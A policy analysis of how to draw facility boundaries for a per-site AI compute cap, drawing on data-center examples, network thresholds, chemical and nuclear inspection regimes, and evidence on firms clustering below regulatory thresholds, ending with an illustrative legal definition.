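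In 2024, Patel and colleagues described two regional groups of Google campuses. The western group has campuses in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, which are about 15 miles from each other, and one in Lincoln, Nebraska, about 50 miles away. Google was connecting them with faster fiber, and Patel and colleagues expected the group to host a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. They expected the other group, three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025.

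Epoch AI lists the campuses separately. The figures below come from its *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Lincoln* and *Google Columbus*, updated in August and September 2026.

| Campus | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs (East) | 339,000 | 237 |
| Omaha | 199,000 | 237 |
| Lincoln | 198,000 | 141 |
| Columbus | 332,000 | 303 |

The three western campuses have 736,000 H100e in total, or 1,068,000 with Columbus. Google would comply with a cap of 1 million if the regulator counted by campus or region, but would exceed it by 68,000 if the two regions counted as one facility. These totals leave out Papillion and the older western part of Council Bluffs. Patel and colleagues thought Google could connect the two regions further to train a single model.

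The western group may soon exceed the cap. Epoch AI projects 672,000 H100e at Lincoln by late 2027 and 904,000 at Omaha by the third quarter of 2028. Each campus would still comply on its own, but those two alone would total 1,576,000 H100e.

Rankings of the largest AI sites already depend on whether linked campuses count as one. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks groups of campuses that train models together, and it put Google's Omaha and Columbus groups in the top two places. Epoch AI, which counts each campus separately, expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked that site fourth.

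Google's network has grown since then. In April 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) announced a network that can connect 134,000 TPUs with up to 47 petabits per second of bandwidth. Google calls this approach "campus-as-a-computer". For very large runs across several sites, Google also uses its existing Jupiter network, which gives the chips access to storage and general-purpose computers.

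Google Cloud says it can combine more than a million TPUs at multiple sites into one training cluster. This describes what the equipment can do, and Google has not said which sites would take part.

### Nvidia's equipment for other companies

Microsoft and Google designed much of their own networking, but smaller companies can now buy equipment for the same purpose. In 2025 Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS Ethernet for connecting distant data centers. ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Announces Spectrum-XGS Ethernet* (2025) lists its main features as traffic control that adjusts to distance, precise management of delays, and monitoring along the whole connection. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it could link data centers "across cities, nations and continents". The cloud company CoreWeave planned to use it to turn its data centers into "a single, unified supercomputer", according to Digital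 IT News' *NVIDIA Spectrum-XGS Ethernet Unveiled for Connecting Data Centers at AI Scale*.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has also tested long-distance training itself, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart to train a model with 340 billion parameters. In August 2026, Nvidia's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* advised companies that had outgrown a single data center that the network "has to stop being a site boundary". This is marketing, but it shows that customers other than the largest cloud companies may soon have distant sites that can work together.

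### The case for a connection test

A distance test would leave large gaps in a cap meant to limit training runs. It would permit Epoch AI's entire 23-site network. It would also treat the Fairwater sites as unrelated, although Microsoft built the link between them for joint training and advertises it.

Companies also have good reasons to spread AI work across sites even without a cap. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, explain that data is much easier to move than electricity, so Google distributes AI work across campuses to get around the power limits of any single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, predicts that power constraints will increase the use of distributed training. A boundary based on distance could therefore become less meaningful over time, even if nobody tried to exploit it.

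Under a connection test, neighboring buildings can also count as separate facilities. At Abilene, Microsoft's buildings would count separately from Oracle's as long as no fast link joined them, and no one would need to determine who controls the land.

### The case against it

The oil industry objected to functional links in air permits on the grounds that almost everything is connected, and critics can repeat that objection here. Koley and Singh write that Google's network has more than 10 million kilometers of fiber and connects 43 cloud regions. If any fast connection is enough to make two sites one facility, and connections count in a chain, all of Google's data centers could be one facility. The cap would then limit the company's total computing capacity. Lawmakers may want such a limit, but they should adopt it openly instead of calling it a per-site cap.

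Companies can also upgrade a link without laying new cable. In Epoch AI's cost estimate, one channel of light carries 800 gigabits per second, and a pair of fibers can carry 64 channels, or 51.2 terabits per second. A company that started with one channel could add the other 63 by installing new equipment at the ends of the cable, which would cut the time for the 2-terabyte exchange from 20 seconds to about 0.31 seconds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that the United States has large amounts of unused fiber, so joining two existing sites may require little new cable.

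Connecting two compliant sites, or upgrading the link between them, could therefore create an illegal facility without any change to their chips or buildings. The law could require companies to get approval before making or upgrading such a connection, much as it might for a new hall. But regulators would then have to review many ordinary network upgrades unrelated to joint training.

It is also unclear how a company should correct a violation. If the Fairwater sites together exceeded the cap, Microsoft could remove chips from either site or disconnect them from each other. Disconnecting them would be enough if the cap is meant to limit training runs, but not if it is meant to limit how much computing capacity one company holds.

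Lawmakers could answer some of these objections by setting two caps, one on the capacity at a defined place and another on all the capacity that can train one model together. This would keep the meaning of "site" clear, but they would still have to define what counts as a connection for the second cap.

### Thresholds based on bandwidth

A bandwidth threshold is the most obvious way to define the connection, and Executive Order 14110 used one of 100 gigabits per second. The formula can show how much bandwidth a company needs if it knows how long the chips compute between exchanges and how much delay it accepts. For the 2-terabyte exchange over 1,000 kilometers:

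| Computing between exchanges | Added training time | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 percent | 67 Tbit/s |
| 5 seconds | 50 percent | 6.4 Tbit/s |
| 1 hour | 5 percent | 89 Gbit/s |

The executive order's threshold is about 670 times too low to identify links for the training in the first row, but it is about right for the last. The bandwidth needed in every row also rises with model size, so no single threshold separates links that allow joint training from links that don't.

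A low bandwidth threshold would include many links that carry ordinary traffic. Koley and Singh describe a Google service that connects customers' own data centers to Google's in steps of 3.2 terabits per second. Customers can use it to move training data to the chips. Moving a petabyte takes 0.7 hours, compared with 22.2 hours at 100 gigabits per second. Such a link would be far above the executive order's threshold even if the chips at the two ends never worked on the same model.

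A high threshold for link speed could become outdated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes research on methods that let parts of a training run get slightly out of sync, which reduces the need for constant communication. If these methods work well for the largest models, slower links will be enough for joint training.

The ordinary internet is still a poor substitute for dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Sending 2 terabytes at that speed would take about three days. The paper argues that training the largest models over the internet is technically feasible, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough computing capacity this decade. A threshold could therefore exclude home and office connections without much risk.

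### Thresholds based on dedicated fiber or actual use

A test based on dedicated fiber depends on whether a company has reserved the connection for AI work. Microsoft's network would qualify fairly clearly. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* says that Microsoft designed the network specifically for AI and doesn't share it with general cloud traffic. A regulator could use contracts, construction permits and company announcements to help establish whether a connection is reserved.

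But Google also trains across data centers, and Koley and Singh describe its network as "multi-tenant", or shared by many customers and services. If Google's training traffic runs on those shared links, a dedicated-fiber test would count Microsoft's sites as one facility and Google's as several, although both companies use their networks for similar work. The test could also group too many of Microsoft's sites together. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites to earlier AI supercomputers and plans to add more locations, so the facility would grow with each new connection even if most of the sites never shared a job.

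Under a test of actual joint use, a regulator counts sites together only if they work on the same model, which avoids both problems. According to *multicluster training*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. That would be a simple case if the regulator knew which ones it used.

Other cases would be harder to classify because training now includes several kinds of work. One site might generate practice data for a model while another trains the model on it. Epoch AI notes that generating data is easier to spread across sites than the main training phase. The law would have to specify whether such sites count as one, or whether only sites that exchange updates to the same copy of the model do.

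Actual use can also change from week to week. Microsoft says its network lets it allocate different AI workloads dynamically across sites. If sites were counted by actual use, two sites of 600,000 H100e each would be one facility of 1,200,000 during a joint run and two lawful facilities afterward. A company would need to know before building the second site whether it could use both at full capacity.

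Here is how the three kinds of threshold would probably apply to different pairs of sites with the same owner:

| Threshold | Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta | Google's Omaha and Council Bluffs | Two sites that only copy stored files at 400 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth above 100 Gbit/s | One facility | Almost certainly one | One facility |
| Dedicated AI fiber | One facility | Depends on whether other traffic shares the links | Two facilities |
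| Actual joint training | One during a joint run | One during a joint run | Two facilities |

Lawmakers could combine these thresholds, using bandwidth to determine which links a company must report and joint use to determine which sites count together. For example, the company would report all its links above 100 gigabits per second and the jobs that ran across them. It would have some paperwork to file for the pair that only copies files, but that pair would still count as two facilities. The regulator would depend on the company's own job records to tell that pair apart from Fairwater, because the same cable can carry stored files one day and model updates the next.

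## Which boundaries could international inspectors check?

A national regulator can order a company to hand over records of its computing jobs and punish it for lying. International inspectors depend on a government's declarations and on the access it grants them, and that government may want to hide a breach. A treaty that set a per-site cap would therefore need a boundary that outsiders can check.

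For decades, chemical weapons and nuclear inspectors have worked under treaties that define both the places countries must declare and the areas inspectors may enter, which are not always the same.

### Unit, plant and plant site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers ordinary factories that make or use certain chemicals. Countries declare these factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three levels, each inside the next:

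- A unit is the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more units.
- A plant site is the "local integration" of one or more plants under one operational control, including shared infrastructure such as offices, utilities and waste treatment.

On an AI campus, a cluster would roughly correspond to a unit, a hall or building to a plant, and all the buildings that one operator runs to a plant site. The definition of a plant site combines a control test with a loose distance test, since it sets no maximum distance for "local". At Abilene, Oracle's and Microsoft's halls would probably count as two plant sites.

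Operational control may follow a company's business groups, and not necessarily ownership, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), which is advice from the US Commerce Department. If a cap copied this reading, an AI company might try to split one campus into two sites by moving half of its halls to a new division. The bulletin also notes that a plant site may include shared infrastructure that its operator does not control. At a data center, this might be a landlord's substation.

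OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) lists confusion between plants and units among the most common problems in one large category of declarations. It advises treating a building with several equipment setups as one plant with several units, but a plant can also consist of several integrated buildings. Drafters who used "hall" and "building" as legal terms could expect similar confusion.

### Thresholds at different levels

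The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers ones that industry makes in large quantities. A site comes under the rules when its yearly amount of a chemical exceeds a threshold, but the amount counted is not always the site's total.

| Rule | Yearly threshold | What counts toward it |
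|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, declaration | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Each plant or the whole site, depending on the country |
| Schedule 3, declaration | 30 tonnes | Each plant alone |
| Schedule 3, routine inspection | 200 tonnes | All declared plants on the site together |
| Other organic chemicals, declaration | 200 tonnes | The whole site |
| Organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, declaration | 30 tonnes of one chemical | Each plant alone |

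Suppose two plants at one site make the same Schedule 3 chemical. The US federal regulation *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* (eCFR) requires companies to leave out any plant that made 30 tonnes or less.

| Plant A (tonnes) | Plant B (tonnes) | Actual total | Counted total | Open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 25 | 205 | 180 | No |
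| 180 | 35 | 215 | 215 | Yes |
| 28 | 28 | 56 | 0 | No |

In the first row, the site makes more than 200 tonnes but avoids routine inspection because Plant B is too small to count. Seven plants making 30 tonnes each would produce 210 tonnes without any declaration. The minimum spares small producers some paperwork, but a similar minimum would make a compute cap easy to evade. If halls below 100,000 H100e did not count, a company could put 95,000 in each of twelve halls, and none of the campus's 1,140,000 H100e would count toward the cap.

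Governments also apply the Schedule 2 thresholds differently. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) describe three plants at one site that expect to make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold. The site has to declare all three because their combined total is 125 kilograms. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the threshold to each plant separately, so the same three plants would apparently have nothing to declare. A treaty with a compute cap would have to specify the level at which countries add up their chips. Otherwise, each government could choose the level that suits its own companies.

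Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, access also depends on the level. Inspectors focus on the declared plants. At a Schedule 2 site they can enter other parts to clear up ambiguities, but at a Schedule 3 site the inspected country must agree to the extent of that access.

A country can request a challenge inspection at any location in another country. The request specifies a perimeter, the inspected country may propose an alternative, and the inspectors and that country then negotiate the final one. A similar procedure could help with AI campuses that have no obvious edge, although the negotiation would also give an operator time to prepare.

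### Facility and site in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, defines a "facility" as a reactor, an enrichment plant or another listed installation, or any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. The effective kilogram is a measure that accounts for the material's type and enrichment.

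A "site" is wider than a facility. The country draws the site's outline when it gives the IAEA design information about the facility, but it must include nearby installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment. It must also supply a map and describe every building on the site, including its purpose, and update this information each year.

The wider term is a response to Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the program was at Tuwaitha, a research complex where the IAEA had regularly inspected declared material while undeclared work went on in other buildings. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how the events in Iraq led to a long review of safeguards and then to the negotiation of the protocol.

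Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors can go anywhere on a site to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but they can give two hours or less if they are already inspecting the site. They are not allowed to check every building as a matter of routine, and the country can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets.

Suppose the invented company with eight buildings of 150,000 H100e each declares only six, for a total of 900,000, and describes the other two as ordinary storage. Inspectors who could enter only declared AI halls would confirm the 900,000. With access to the whole site, they could open the other two buildings and find that the company had 1,200,000.

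The same arrangement would help at Meta's Prometheus, where Epoch AI at first mistakenly included five ordinary data centers. Those buildings would be on the map, and an inspector could check that they had no AI chips. At Abilene, a treaty could count Oracle's and Microsoft's chips separately but open the whole campus to inspectors.

A country could still draw a site's outline too tightly. The protocol partly addresses this by letting the IAEA ask about places outside the site that the agency thinks "might be functionally related" to the site's activities. The country must make every reasonable effort to answer. With a similar power, an AI inspectorate could ask about a campus at the other end of a fiber link without first proving that the campus and the site were one facility.

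### What an AI campus looks like from above

Some of the evidence is available without anyone's permission. Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans, stands beside the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators stand in rows along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
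- A substation connects the campus to the grid. In the United States it is usually in the open, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

The researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for an estimated total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating the capacity from the cooling water flow listed in a permit gives almost the same figure.

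Permits often list the number of generators and the planned buildings, and sometimes the owner. But not every country or local government publishes permits, so an international inspector could not count on having them.

Epoch AI's cooling model has matched other evidence fairly well, with estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. Some of that agreement is expected because the researchers tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

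Epoch AI's power estimates usually have a margin of error of a factor of 1.4. If the same margin applied to computing capacity, a site estimated at between about 714,000 and 1,400,000 H100e could plausibly be above or below a cap of 1 million. Epoch AI's latest figures for Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and Prometheus are all in that range. An inspector could therefore use images alone to choose which campuses to visit, but would need other evidence to determine which of these four complied.

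The database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, although they accept smaller ones abroad, and most of the sites in the database are in the United States, so the 46 percent figure is not a detection rate. They acknowledge that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity. A cap of 1 million H100e concerns much larger sites, which are harder to miss.

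Inspectors cannot determine where a campus ends from images alone. When Epoch AI measured Colossus 1, its researchers traced the cleared land rather than property lines. They included the substations next to the building, regardless of who owned the land, but left out more distant power plants. The outline enclosed 0.39 square kilometers, of which the main building took up 0.07. An inspector applying a fence-line or parcel rule would also need land records.

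### What inspectors would have to ask for

It is harder to tell what is inside a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, although thermal images may show whether a data center is in use. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

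Images may not reveal who owns the chips either, and Epoch AI's H100e figures often depend on a guess about the owner. The user of a data center is often secret, and images do not show internal networks.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for the use of known AI data centers and make sure that nobody is hiding data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The main evidence would come from security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images would only supplement these sources.

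The plan from Baker and colleagues covers more than a cap requires, including which models, data and code a company uses. To check a boundary, inspectors might need only to count the chips and record which halls exchange data. Power sensors could help them count the chips, and network taps could help them trace the data. But Baker and colleagues expect that the technical methods could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation.

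*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, for example by checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. This would expose fewer trade secrets than a full search. But it would not reveal an undeclared hall, because inspectors can sample only racks they know about.

### The four tests compared

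| Test | What images show | What needs documents or access | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Gaps between buildings | Which buildings contain AI chips | Easy |
| Timing | Land clearing, roofs and cooling equipment | When chips start running, and later refits | Moderate |
| Control | Almost nothing | Leases, chip purchases and service contracts | Hard |
| Connection | Almost nothing | Network diagrams, cable inspections, and traffic or job records | Hardest |

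Inspectors could check distance even if a country refused to let them in. Such a refusal is realistic, because Soviet objections to on-site inspection long held up arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

Images show reliably when buildings were constructed, but less reliably when they started operating. Epoch AI estimated that 18 buildings were running at New Carlisle when only seven were, according to Amazon's reported account. Drones with thermal cameras can make such estimates more accurate, but an international inspector would need permission to fly them.

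If the boundary depends on who controls the halls, inspectors could begin with a declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires countries to name the owner or operator of each declared site and plant. But a government trying to evade the cap could register each hall to a different company and supply genuine documents for all of them. Inspectors would then have to find out who gave the orders, probably through interviews.

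A connection test is also difficult to verify because inspectors must often prove that a link does not exist. An operator can show them a declared cable in minutes. To rule out an undeclared one, they would have to examine every place where fiber leaves a building, and then establish what the permitted cables carry. Inspectors with access to a whole campus could do this for neighboring halls. For sites as far apart as Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta, they would need access at both ends, and sites that far apart could be in different countries.

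### Chips can be moved

Critics could object that the chemical and nuclear precedents do not apply to AI facilities. Reactors and chemical production lines stay in place, so it is easy to define a site by its equipment, but an operator can move AI chips by truck.

Nuclear and chemical facilities pose some of the same problems for inspectors as AI facilities. Nuclear material is portable, but the IAEA defines some facilities by the amount a location "customarily" uses, so emptying a building just before a visit would not change its status. Chemical plants can switch products. Countries must declare whether a Schedule 2 plant is dedicated to its chemical or multipurpose, and inspectors consider how easily someone could convert it.

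Large numbers of chips moved out of a facility would also need a building to house them. In Epoch AI's cost model, the land, building and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power. An empty hall that could hold the contents of one 103-megawatt Abilene building would therefore cost about $1.2 billion, and its cooling equipment and power supply would probably be visible from above.

Moving the racks would take time. At about 2.5 H100e per GPU and 72 GPUs per rack, an average Abilene building has roughly 700 racks. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 site, so an operator could clear the building before they arrived by removing six racks an hour. With the IAEA's usual 24 hours' notice, it would have to remove 29 an hour.

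Tracking the chips' locations could help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that operators could fake the results by tampering with the chips or with GPS signals. Small collections of chips would still be easy to move and hide. This matters more for the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100e than for a cap of 1 million.

The objection applies most strongly to a connection test, because an operator can disconnect two halls without moving any equipment. Even two hours' notice would be enough time to disable a link. Inspectors would need records from before the visit, such as logs from network taps that the operator could not alter.

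## How exact should the boundary rule be?

Lawmakers can write a boundary as a rule, which settles the answer in advance, or as a standard, which leaves officials or judges to decide each case. A rule could count AI halls within one mile of each other as one facility, while a standard could count halls together if they operate as one facility. Many laws are somewhere in between. FERC's Order 872, for example, has fixed answers at short and long distances and a case-by-case inquiry for the distances between them.

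*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules are typically more expensive to create than standards, because lawmakers have to study the question first. Standards tend to be more expensive to use, because each company has to work out what the law means for its own plans, and an official or judge has to work it out again afterward. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can find out more cheaply what it requires.

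### How often the regulator would use the rule

Lawmakers write a rule once, but it saves effort each time someone applies it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore favors rules for frequent activities and standards for rare and varied ones. Many small dry cleaners dispose of similar chemicals, so it makes sense to specify the permitted methods in advance. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the savings might never justify the work of writing a rule.

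A rule is cheaper if:

number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule

If the studies needed to set a fixed distance cost $20 million, and each decision under the rule saves $500,000 in legal and inspection work, the rule pays for itself after 40 decisions. A cap of 1 million H100e might not require that many for years, because only two of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, exceed it, and a handful of others are close. On this count alone, a standard would be cheaper.

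But the saving per decision could be far larger than $500,000. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. If capital costs 5 percent a year, leaving such a campus idle for one month while officials decide costs about $149 million. A rule that prevented one such delay would save seven times what the rule cost.

The number of disputes also understates how often companies would use the rule. Kaplow points out that an activity can be frequent even if few cases reach a court. A developer may compare dozens of plots and layouts before choosing one, and would have to apply the rule to each.

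Licensing narrows the difference between the two approaches. If a company needs approval before it builds, it gets a definite answer before construction under either one. But it may have bought the land and ordered equipment by then, so a rule would still help it plan.

The main argument against an exact rule is evasion. Using tax evasion as an example, Kaplow notes that specific laws can be easier to get around and that some uncertainty may be desirable. The companies a compute cap would cover can afford good lawyers, and they choose their own building sites.

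There are few enough sites to review each one carefully, but it is still worth settling the easy cases in advance because the investments are so large. How much room to leave for review depends partly on how strongly companies respond to a fixed limit. England's solar farms and France's small firms provide some evidence of that response.

### Solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

Until the end of 2025, a solar farm in England with a capacity above 50 megawatts needed consent from a government minister under the regime for nationally significant infrastructure. Smaller ones needed only planning permission from the local council. Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024) counted 174 solar farms built or planned at 49.9 megawatts and none proposed between 50 and 99.9 megawatts.

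Developers could legally exceed the threshold, but doing so was slow and expensive. According to *6 months on* (2026), a consultancy review by Frankham X Alpaca Communications, national consent typically took three to four and a half years, while councils took 12 to 18 months when they approved a project the first time. A developer offered a 75-megawatt grid connection would often build only 50 megawatts and leave the rest unused. A compute cap would prohibit exceeding the threshold altogether, so companies would have at least as much reason to stay below it.

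The government concluded that the 50-megawatt threshold was distorting the market. In Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025), the energy minister, Lord Hunt, tells a House of Lords committee that developers were artificially capping projects just below the threshold. Solar panels had become more efficient since Parliament set it in 2008, so a 50-megawatt solar farm was now smaller. The government first proposed raising the threshold to 150 megawatts, then settled on 100, which took effect on December 31, 2025.

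Six months later, Frankham X Alpaca Communications listed seven early projects in the newly opened range. Two were planned at 55 and 60 megawatts, sizes developers would previously have avoided. The other five were at 98, 98, 99.9, 99.9 and 100 megawatts. The 100-megawatt project is still outside the national regime, which now covers only projects of "more than 100 megawatts" under the UK government's *The Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025). Seven examples can't establish a trend, but they suggest that some of the clustering has moved to the new threshold. The government expected this might happen, and Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025) mentions plans to monitor whether projects cluster below the new threshold.

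The way officials measure capacity also affects what developers build. They measure a solar farm's capacity by adding up the ratings of its inverters, the devices that convert the panels' output for the grid. The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Mr Grubb* concerns a scheme with 16 inverters of 3.125 megawatts each, totalling exactly 50 megawatts. A developer can install more panels behind the same inverters without raising the official figure. TLT's *High Court considers role of National Policy Statement in ‘overplanted’ solar farm*, a law firm's note, reports a ruling that such "overplanting" can be consistent with national policy if the developer justifies it. Similarly, under a compute cap measured in megawatts, a developer could use more efficient chips to add computing power without raising the measured figure.

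A company that stops at 990,000 H100e on one campus complies with the cap. The boundary becomes a problem when the company puts another 990,000 just outside it.

### French firms with 49 employees

French employers take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how these duties affect firm size. Normally the number of firms declines smoothly as size increases. In France they found a bulge that begins at about 46 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor, and that firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 employees stay at 49.

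But employers had reported those numbers. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold. The share with a works council jumped from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared size passed 49, so compliance appeared to depend on declared size, and under-reporting seems to have let firms avoid the requirement.

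Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much. Annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6 percent just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms had staff work longer to avoid hiring, and firms had no obvious reason to falsify those figures. They also saw a less clear drop at 50 in one headcount based on payroll data. Askenazy and colleagues saw no drop in a similar count.

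Both explanations may be partly right, since some firms could limit hiring while others only adjust their paperwork. The payroll evidence suggests that the tax records overstate how many firms stop at 49 employees. The dispute matters for a cap mainly because an AI company could likewise either build only up to the limit or build past it and declare less.

Askenazy and colleagues explain why employers falsified their headcount on the tax return but not in the payroll declarations. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no tax penalty, and inspectors had little interest in it. Errors in the payroll declarations could lead to heavy fines, and payroll software had to produce the declarations automatically. A compute regulator could similarly compare the number of chips a company declares with chip sales and electricity meter readings, which are harder for the company to adjust.

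### Drafting tools and their weaknesses

Order 872 combines a fixed inner distance with a presumption beyond it, which reserves costly inquiries for cases that distance alone can't settle.

The inner distance can still produce odd results. Baxtel lists xAI's Minihard building as 0.24 miles from Macrohard, so a quarter-mile rule would count the two together by a margin of only about 50 feet. A distance limit can also split a large campus. Epoch AI reports that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is about 5 miles long, so halls at opposite ends would fail a one-mile test. Measuring from each hall to the next in a chain would keep such a campus together.

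The presumption that halls count together also has a weakness. It spares the regulator a search for evidence inside the company, but an honest company has to prove that its halls do not work together.

**Counting by company group.** The regulator adds up the halls of a parent company and all its subsidiaries. French data provide slight evidence that this helps. When Garicano and colleagues added subsidiaries together, the break at 50 employees became less pronounced, possibly because some business groups had divided themselves to stay below the threshold.

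A group test requires deciding who belongs to the group, which is hard in cases like Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. The test also misses a customer that rents data halls from several unrelated owners.

**A clause against splitting.** In 2022, Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications for two 49.9-megawatt solar farms on adjoining land. The same agent submitted both, for two companies with the same address, and the land had one owner. Together the farms would have had 99.8 megawatts, almost twice the threshold at the time, and the council asked for advice.

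The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) listed facts that might matter, such as a shared grid connection, a shared operator, and construction by the same contractor at the same time. The developer said the farms would operate independently, which was also relevant. The Inspectorate did not say how to weigh these facts and knew of no court ruling on the question.

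An explicit clause could require officials to count such pairs together, and the EU rulings on splitting suggest that it need not depend on the company's motive. But to apply the clause, officials would have to identify the single project that the company has split. That is easy if the company published a plan for the whole campus, but hard if it adds a hall five years later for a new customer.

Another option is to let officials extend the regime to particular cases below the threshold. In England, the government can direct a smaller renewable energy project into the national regime, according to a UK government policy statement. A compute regulator with a similar power could review a suspicious pair of facilities without first proving that they were one site. Companies would then be less certain that staying below the limit was enough.

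**Advance rulings** let a company describe its plans and get a binding answer before it builds, which gives a standard some of the certainty of a rule. Newark and Sherwood council could not get such an answer because the Planning Inspectorate had no power to give one. About six weeks after the council's query, the Inspectorate replied that only the courts could interpret the law definitively, and it pointed out that building without the required national consent is an offense.

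A ruling depends on the facts in the application, so it should lapse if they change. Companies could also submit one layout after another until they found the smallest gap that the regulator would accept. Publishing the rulings would make the treatment of companies more equal, but it would also show every other developer what that gap is. Kaplow describes how precedents gradually turn a standard into a rule, but with only a few large sites, it might take years to build up enough rulings to be useful.

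The regulator could require companies to report sales, leases and new fast links, because the owner, the user and the network can all change after it has drawn the boundary. Kaplow considers self-reporting efficient when those who report can get the information much more cheaply than the government can, which is clearly true of a company's own cables. The French headcounts show the risk that companies will tend to report numbers on the favorable side of the line when nobody checks them.

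### An illustrative definition

The following definition combines these tools. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from existing laws and datasets that had other purposes.

1. A company controls an AI hall if it, or another company in its group, can decide how many AI chips run there.
2. AI halls under the same control are one facility if their nearest walls are no more than one mile apart. A hall that is this close to any hall in a facility belongs to that facility.
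3. AI halls under the same control that are more than one mile but no more than 10 kilometers apart are one facility, unless the company proves that it runs them separately.
4. If a company divides a single project into several sites, owners or phases, and the project as a whole would exceed the cap, the regulator may count the parts together. The company's reasons for dividing it do not matter.
5. If a company asks whether planned halls would be one facility, the regulator must answer within 90 days. The answer is binding as long as the facts in the request remain true.
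6. A company must notify the regulator at least 30 days before it sells or leases an AI hall, changes who can decide how many chips run there, or connects the hall to another at more than 100 gigabits per second.

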